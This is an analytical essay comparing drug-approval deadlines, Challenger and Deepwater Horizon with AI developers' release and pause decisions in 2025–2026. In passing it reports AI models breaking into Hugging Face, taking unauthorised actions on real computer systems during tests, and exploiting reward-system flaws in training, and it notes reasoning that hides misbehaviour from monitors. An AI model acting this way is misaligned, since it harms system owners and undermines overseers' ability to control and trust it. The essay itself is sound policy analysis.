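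Employees who have resigned tend to be more critical of their companies. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", using the word "gambling" that March and Shapira's managers rejected. He said the companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

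David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

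*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a longer account of the essay from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), is sensational in tone but includes more of the argument. Robinson argues that trial and error guarantees occasional failures, and that these grow as the systems become more powerful. Robinson also could not recall a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

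This disagreement is more about learning than about attitudes to risk. Iterative deployment works well when failures are small enough to survive and informative enough to prevent the next one. A company that relied on it to prevent extinction would discover its mistake too late to correct it. But careful releases can reveal smaller faults that laboratory tests miss, so Robinson's argument is strongest against releases where the first serious failure could be irreversible.

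Executives and researchers at the same company may also disagree. The New Voice of Ukraine summarises more than 20 interviews that Axios conducted with people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought humans could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new models immediately. Researchers accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. The people who worry most may be more willing to talk to journalists, so the interviews are better evidence of a split than of how many people are on each side.

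### Self-interest

Critics doubt that these warnings are disinterested. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the alarm a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The suggestion about Coxon would need evidence, but the companies' financial interest in regulation is easier to see.

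In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argues that large developers can easily afford auditors and compliance staff, but the same requirements could ruin a start-up. A limit on the speed of progress could also protect whichever company is ahead. Warnings may attract investors, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds valuable. Trent still accepts that swarms of AI agents and recursive self-improvement are real dangers.

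In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's share sale. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that is seriously worried but expects rivals to continue may want the money to compete with them, including on safety. Going public also gives the company new shareholders who will dislike delays.

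Lobbying can reveal more about a company's position than essays do. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of supporting regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. A company could support a good federal law while opposing a badly written state one, but its public support would mean little if it opposed every binding version of a rule it claimed to want.

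A warning can be true whatever the speaker's motive. The same facts could lead a frightened executive and a cynical one to ask for the same laws, and many executives may be both worried and eager to win. We should give more weight to statements when the speaker gives something up to make them. Robinson and Coxon gave up their jobs, whereas a chief executive who asks the government to slow every company gives up much less. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for strict limits on the same day. Agreement among rivals makes it less likely that the limits favour only one of them, but the limits could still favour all three over smaller competitors.

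### What a call for limits reveals about preferences

If these requests are sincere, executives would rather see everyone slow down than see everyone race, but that preference doesn't show whether they are risk averse. In Gan's model, three risk-neutral labs race even though a common rule would make all of them better off. Each lab would sign a letter asking for such a rule and keep racing until it existed. Continuing to build while asking for limits is therefore not necessarily hypocritical, and it isn't evidence of risk seeking.

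A stated probability is similarly limited because it leaves out what an executive would give up to reduce the danger. We would learn more if executives said how many months they would delay their next model, while rivals kept developing theirs, to remove a 1% chance that it causes a catastrophe. An executive who would give up more than the expected loss would be risk averse, but we could tell only if we also knew how they valued the delay and the catastrophe.

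Amodei's hope for an extra year or two comes close to an answer because it includes a length of time. But he describes a coordinated slowdown, which would give developers that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would remove most of the usual disadvantage of delay, so even a fairly risk-seeking executive might be glad to wait.

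## Deadlines and rare disasters in other industries

The records of some older industries, unlike executives' statements, show what people did when they faced both a deadline and a rare hazard. Drug approval has the best of these records, because researchers can compare hundreds of decisions, most of which turned out well.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines for at least 90% of its reviews. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments, and ten months (originally twelve) for most others.

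*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper originally reported severe safety problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. A severe problem meant a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

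FDA staff found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but replied that the agency's own records also lacked many. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The FDA published its own count, also of 88 and 226 drugs. The last row below combines its two lists and counts any drug on both once.

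| | Near the deadline (88 drugs) | Other times (226 drugs) | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 19% |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 40% |
| Either | 13 (15%) | 23 (10%) | Not reported |

The two sides therefore find the same rate for near-deadline drugs and disagree mainly about the rate for other drugs. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a new problem. Seven of the 19 warnings in the FDA's comparison group were for antidepressants and antipsychotics, and in the mid-2000s the agency added warnings to whole classes of these drugs. Without those seven, the comparison rate falls from 10% to 7%.

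The FDA is right that neither of the differences it found is statistically significant. But with only 11 withdrawals in total, its test would probably have missed a real doubling of the risk.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and found a clear effect on timing across 1,034 drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. There was no such surge before the deadlines existed, and for standard drugs it moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress shortened their deadline.

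The safety analysis covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved near a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

Three FDA employees, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed this result too. Their paper, *Time Enough for Safety*, argued that the 2012 analysis contained errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected both problems, the link was no longer robust or significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) studied 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* and also found no link between review time and later safety problems.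 Priority drugs had 3.5 times the odds of a later boxed warning. But as Mezher (2017) notes in *FDA Officials*, doctors accept more risk from drugs for serious conditions, so faster review may not be the cause.

The 2017 study covers only drugs that companies submitted after November 1997. It excludes Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar, three of the five drugs on the FDA's own list that were approved near a deadline and later withdrawn, so it provides little evidence about the early years of the deadlines, when haste may have done the most harm. The FDA's critics and its employees both had a position to defend. Deadlines clearly changed the timing of drug approvals, but whether they made the drugs less safe remains uncertain.

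### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined 3,312 drug approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe and Asia. December had 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

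Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. The US estimate is only marginally significant when drugs are compared with others for the same disease from the same year, but the European one is stronger. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers try to finish pending applications before a natural break. Consistent with this, reports of harm were more frequent for December drugs approved in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month.

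They also tested several rival explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and differences in market size did not explain the extra reports. Companies could have timed risky applications to come due in December, but drugs expected to get a December decision had no more adverse effects than the rest, while drugs approved in December did. Some unmeasured difference between the drugs could still be responsible, and a report of an adverse effect doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

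Cohen and colleagues think rushed reviewers tend to approve drugs rather than reject them because everyone can see how many drugs an agency approves, while harm may take years to appear. They estimate that the rush causes at least 1,400 deaths a year, but they cannot say whether it does more harm than good because they did not measure how many patients benefited from the drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues describe the FDA's formal deadlines in much the same way. A missed deadline is easy to see and can quickly cost the agency money, whereas damage from a poor decision is uncertain and slow. This closely resembles the choice between delaying and releasing an AI model, but it doesn't follow that reviewers knowingly gambled. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that hurried staff consulted outside advisers less and had too little time to write careful labels. If so, reviewers may have approved drugs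 whose dangers they hadn't noticed. Schick, Miller and colleagues go further, concluding that reviewers couldn't have foreseen most of the later problems from the data they had. None of these studies recorded how large reviewers thought the risk was, so they can't show whether reviewers accepted the risk or misjudged it.

Pressure for fast drug reviews continues. Peter Stein, who once led the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month reviews under a recent voucher programme almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from a drug industry conference. The agency has awarded 22 vouchers and has reportedly shelved the programme, although the health department says it continues (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

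It will be hard to tell whether those reviews were too fast. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* reports that the FDA took safety action within five years on 14% of the drugs it approved after a 2007 safety law. At that rate, the FDA would take safety action on about three of 22 drugs even if it had reviewed them all carefully.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated.

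NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. It had postponed the January 1986 Challenger launch three times and called it off once. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. Much colder weather was forecast. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. In a private discussion, one Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

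The people who approved the launch differed in what they knew about the risk they accepted. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the engineers' objections. Thiokol's managers did hear them, but nobody gave them a probability. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected most strongly, testified that he had no data to quantify his concern. The managers decided that the evidence was inconclusive, which was also the most convenient conclusion for a company that wanted to please its customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had not knowingly traded safety for the schedule, but had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal.

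The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers had also treated a warning as a success, as many participants in the near-miss experiments did. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the ring was not designed to erode at all.

Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets didn't support the managers' figure, since 121 of about 2,900 had failed.

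NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more was 39% if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was.

These estimates could lead people with the same attitude to risk to opposite launch decisions. Suppose that losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a delay that would prevent the loss. At a risk of 1 in 100, the break-even factor is 39 for someone with typical attitudes and 100 for someone risk neutral, so both would delay. At 1 in 100,000, the factors are about 8,300 and 100,000, so both would launch. The real decision was more complicated, because waiting for warmer weather would have removed only the part of the risk that came from the cold.

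Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their own figure. He wrote that they might have been sincere, or they might have wanted to reassure the government to protect NASA's funding. Outsiders have the same problem when an AI executive gives a low estimate of risk.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The project was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget, and each extra day cost roughly $1 million.

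A national commission reported on the disaster in January 2011. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, each of which had a safer alternative. At least seven of the decisions saved time. Halliburton supplied the cement that was meant to seal the well, and Transocean owned the rig.

| Decision | Saved time? | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not waiting for more centralisers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole | Yes | BP on shore |
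| Not waiting for tests of the cement's stability, or not redesigning the mixture | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, on shore |
| Not running instruments down the well to check the cement | Yes | BP on shore |
| Using leftover material in the fluid that kept drilling mud and seawater apart | Yes | BP on shore |
| Removing heavy mud from the pipe above the well before setting a final cement plug | Unclear | BP on shore |
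| Setting that plug unusually deep, in seawater | Unclear | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval |
| Not adding further physical barriers | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not investigating further after a troubling pressure test | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
| Doing other work that made it harder to monitor the well while removing the mud | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

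The evidence mostly suggests that people mistakenly believed the well was safe, not that they knowingly risked a blowout to save money. Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, said that his team had not found a single case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. In an email about the missing centralisers, a BP engineer wrote that the job would "probably be fine". The problem he had in mind was having to repair the cement later. On the rig, the crew saw pressure build up during the test when it should have stayed at zero. They accepted a wrong explanation and concluded that the cement had sealed the well.

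A rough calculation supports this interpretation. BP eventually put the cost of the disaster at about $65 billion. If checking the cement would have taken half a day and cost about $500,000, the disaster cost 130,000 times as much. A risk-neutral company would have run the check to remove a risk of just 1 in 130,000, and the 1992 estimates imply that a typical person would have done so for a risk of 1 in 3 million. BP couldn't have known the final cost in advance, but even a tenth of it would have justified the check at very low risks. BP's team had decided to skip the check if they saw no sign of cement leaking into the surrounding rock, and they saw none, so they probably thought the check would tell them nothing new.

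Incentives may still have influenced what people believed. Staff could see the cost of every late day, and someone already six weeks behind has a reason to accept a reassuring explanation. Limited liability seems less important. US law capped a company's liability for economic damage from an offshore spill at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs, but the cap had exceptions and BP waived it. It is hard to imagine the crew thinking about the cap when they interpreted the pressure test.

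### The bias in studying only disasters

Inquiries after a disaster nearly always find a tight schedule and an ignored warning. Successful projects may have had them too, but those projects are rarely investigated. Suppose that engineers object before 900 of 1,000 launches, that managers always overrule them, and that 1% of launches fail whether or not anyone objected. Nine of the ten failures would then follow an overruled warning, even though launches with warnings were no more likely to fail than the others.

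Looking only at failures can also hide a real cause. Before the Challenger launch, managers and engineers discussed flights with damaged O-rings and found damage at both low and high temperatures. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, the danger of cold weather became fairly obvious. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

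People who were cautious also rarely get credit in hindsight. In 2006, ExxonMobil stopped drilling its Blackbeard well in the Gulf of Mexico over safety concerns, after spending more than $150 million. Another company later drilled the same well deeper without a blowout. ExxonMobil may still have been right to stop, since drilling a dangerous well doesn't always cause a blowout, but a history of blowouts would leave out its decision.

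The drug studies largely avoid this bias because they include approved drugs that caused no trouble. But they leave out drugs the FDA rejected, so they can't show how often a deadline led to a hasty rejection. For AI, a fair test would need a list of all the releases developers considered, including those they delayed, with the warnings and risk estimates executives had at the time.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

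Deadlines offer the most direct parallel with AI. An AI company's investors and customers can see a launch date as clearly as a drug company can see a review deadline, and an executive can set a launch date without any law. Based on the work of Cohen and colleagues, researchers could look for releases that bunch before the end of a quarter or a major event, and for weaker testing of the models in those bunches. But frontier developers release far fewer models than the FDA approves drugs, so if 314 drugs were too few to settle the argument over deadlines, a few dozen models will not settle it for AI.

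Both settings also have experts who disagree with their managers. Like Boisjoly, safety researchers at AI companies have the difficult task of quantifying a danger that has not yet appeared. At Thiokol, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe. A developer that requires proof of danger before it delays a release will probably release more dangerous models than one that requires proof of safety, even if both have the same attitude to risk.

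AI technology is much less stable. Shuttles changed between flights, but the O-ring joint that failed on Challenger had already shown damage on earlier flights. A new AI model can have abilities that none of its predecessors had, so past incidents are a weaker guide to how it will fail. NASA's managers could also have checked their estimate against thousands of rocket launches, and the FDA knows roughly how often new drugs need safety action. An executive who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 may be as wrong as NASA's managers were, but has no comparable failure rate to check the estimate against.

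The industries also differ in who makes the final decision. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, even though the US government now examines some models first. Challenger is closer to AI, because NASA both ran the shuttle and decided whether it was safe to fly. But outside approval doesn't guarantee caution. The offshore regulator approved BP's plan for the deep cement plug, and the FDA's own deadlines started the argument about hasty drug reviews.

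## Release and delay decisions at AI developers

AI developers have released too few frontier models for the kind of statistics that drug researchers use, so the evidence consists of individual decisions. The table lists the main decisions from 2025 and 2026 in which a developer went ahead despite a safety concern or accepted a delay. In every case, a catastrophe would have hurt mostly people outside the company. The companies have publicly explained most of these decisions, but without estimating how likely the danger was.

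| When | Decision | What delay cost or would have cost | The concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | OpenAI gave some safety testers days instead of months | A later launch | Testers might miss dangerous abilities |
| Some months before July 2026 | OpenAI went on testing new models after two employees objected | Missed release dates | Weak monitoring during tests |
| April 2026 | Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month | Slower work on new models | Flaws that teach models to cheat |
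| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | "Great cost and delays" | A model with possibly critical hacking ability |
| August 2026 | Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks | Slower training | Reckless behaviour by models in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | Theft of the model, and poor alignment |
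| November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Sales of the new models | Weak filters against misuse |
| November 2026 | Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Slower research | AI that builds its successors too quickly |

### Testing before a launch date

Developers used to hold back some models for much longer. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it, and later delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was.

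Testing later became much shorter. OpenAI compressed the safety review of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to check OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

Automation may well explain some of the difference, but a short test can miss faults that take a long time to find. Suppose testers need two months on average to discover a dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day. A six-month test would find it 95% of the time, and a one-week test only 11% of the time. If an executive initially put the chance of such an ability at 10%, a clean result should lower that figure to about 0.6% after six months of testing, but only to 9% after a week. An executive who finds both results equally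 reassuring will underestimate the danger without being more willing to take risks.

Competition is the simplest explanation for the shorter tests. Neither company had a large AI business to protect when it held back its early models, but a delay of a few months would now lose it far more customers. Experience could also have shortened the tests, since each uneventful launch makes the next one feel safer.

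The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a more direct conflict between safety and a release date. Two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Some months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In response to the article, OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

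The account rests partly on messages the newspaper saw, not only on the memories of unhappy employees. It is the clearest evidence in the record that executives treated delay as a loss, but much weaker evidence that they knowingly gambled, because the newspaper reports no estimate of the danger from either side. Executives might have thought a model in a test was unlikely to hurt anyone, much as BP's engineers thought a bad cement job would only need repairs.

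The company's own losses may also have given it too little reason to be careful. Suppose that a week of extra security work would have prevented the accident, and that OpenAI lost only the two weeks for which it then paused training. The extra week would have been worth it to OpenAI only if the accident had been at least 50% likely. OpenAI's actual losses were larger, but a company that counts only its own lost time will still skip many precautions that the people it endangers would want.

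### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI confirmed its training pause on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it paused because of the July incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI had delayed releases before but had never paused training over safety.

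OpenAI gave no overall figure for the cost, but it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This estimate roughly indicates the resources needed for the kind of precaution the two employees had wanted, and it suggests that the alternative to continuing was not necessarily a long delay.

The new monitoring rules also shift the burden of proof. Morton Thiokol's engineers in effect had to prove the danger. Under OpenAI's rules, if the system raises its most serious alarm, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

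The pause was short. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling Astra out by 7 September, even though the company's own tests had found that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. OpenAI had therefore reduced some dangers but accepted another. It may have judged that the new safeguards were good enough, or that the disadvantages of waiting until researchers could monitor the model better were too great.

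On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The pause probably overlapped with the earlier statement, because the post describes changes from the preceding month. The statement and the pause are compatible, since Anthropic paused only some environments, but anyone comparing the companies in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down.

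Both companies slowed down after an accident, which is consistent with their executives now seeing greater danger, but their incentives had also changed. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had just signed the letter about pacing, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes rivals that appear to be competing over who takes safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. A short pause suits both aims, whatever the executives think about tail risk.

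Anthropic's earlier delays are harder to attribute to public pressure because they came before the accidents. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was exploiting flaws in its reward system. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

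In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before going back to their old work, which took most of them until early summer.

This was a substantial sacrifice, but Anthropic would have had good reason to fix both problems even if catastrophe had been impossible, because a model that cheats in training is a worse product and a company with weak security can lose its most valuable asset to thieves. Its efforts also had gaps. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments, and the security drive largely overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the July accidents happened.

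Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictable limits would also make the companies easier to study, because outsiders would know in advance when each company should stop.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's most expensive announced delay was to pretraining its next model, which Amodei said on 30 November 2026 had been postponed from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. *Anthropic hits pause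 on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

The cost is hard to estimate. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still use the existing models. If the delay makes the new model come out six weeks late, it would cost about $2.3 billion at the earlier rough rate of $5 billion for 90 days.

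Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, about the size Nolan reported for the two developers' planned share sales. If the delay completely removed the danger, a risk-neutral company that cared only about its own value would accept the delay whenever the chance of catastrophe was above about 1 in 430. For someone with the median attitudes from the 1992 study, the threshold would be roughly 1 in 2,300. Anthropic hasn't said how much danger it expects six weeks of work to remove, so the decision fits either attitude. It would even fit a risk-seeking executive who thought the danger was large.

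Shareholders may not have seen the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $70 billion, or 30 times the estimated cost of waiting. Investors might have welcomed a lower risk of a damaging accident. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and one morning's price change could have many causes.

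The timing also made the delay easier to afford. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. Executives who want to protect a share sale have a reason to announce expensive decisions afterwards, though Amodei may simply have decided on the delay when the training run was due to begin.

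How much time the delay gains is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low.

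Both views can be right, because Anthropic has stopped one large training run but not its research. Staff can keep improving their methods until January and then start a better run than they could have started in November. If so, Anthropic loses less than six weeks of its lead, and the delay is weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. But two to three days is a poor measure of the delay's value for safety. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making the new model harder to steal, the world will be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

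A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the pause on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

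Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This case is the closest to a choice between a sure loss and a small chance of disaster, because the company gives up sales of a finished product to avoid harm that might never happen. The pause looks like the caution that the fourfold pattern predicts, but we don't know how likely Anthropic thought serious misuse was, and weak filters can also allow frequent smaller harms that damage its reputation. The pause also has no fixed end, so the sales it loses depend on how quickly the filters improve.

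Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

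### Waiting 14 days or 90

Amodei proposed two versions of the delay in Anthropic's third November decision, which allows an unusually good comparison. Anthropic will not use each model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. If the law required every company to wait, Amodei would set the period at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it substantially.

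Lifland estimates how much each version would slow AI down. The first milestone in the table is AI that fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

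Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If humans lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, and nothing improves during the waiting periods, the promise delays that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

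Amodei's attitude to risk and opinion of the danger are presumably the same in both versions. The main difference is whether rivals also have to wait, and the wait is four to six times as long when they do. Gan's model predicts such a gap, because a lab that delays alone gives up some of its chance of winning and removes only part of the industry's danger. Incentives therefore explain the short wait better than risk seeking does. But the gap may exaggerate the effect of competition, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step.

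### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's early safety framework would have settled some release and delay decisions in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in versions before 2026, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the February 2026 revision because a careful company might pause while careless ones continued.

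Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before it was tested. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models, according to Firstpost. That is a belief about what a pause would achieve, and someone could hold it with any attitude to risk. But a binding promise is most useful when the people who made it later want to break it, and executives under pressure from rivals can easily come to believe that keeping it would be pointless.

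Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. One careful rival is therefore not enough to guarantee a delay in the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for.

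In April 2026, Anthropic updated its policy to make it clearer that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes). The six-week delay seems to be an example. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably didn't apply, because Amodei describes rivals as only a few months apart. A voluntary delay is better evidence of what executives want than one their own rules require.

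Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's equivalent check requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk.

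These clauses make sense if a rival has already made the danger unavoidable. If a criminal can get the same dangerous help from another company's model, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents little harm. The clauses make less sense when each careless release adds a new danger, as it would if either model could escape human control. If every developer were only slightly more careful than the least careful one, a single careless release could also lower safeguards across the industry.

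Another reason for concern is that, under cumulative prospect theory, people give an added risk less weight when some danger already exists. If a rival's release has created a 1% risk, another 0.1 percentage points adds only about 30% as much decision weight as a 0.1% risk would on its own. A typical executive would therefore find it easier to accept the extra danger once a rival had released its model.

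### "Very low" and "low"

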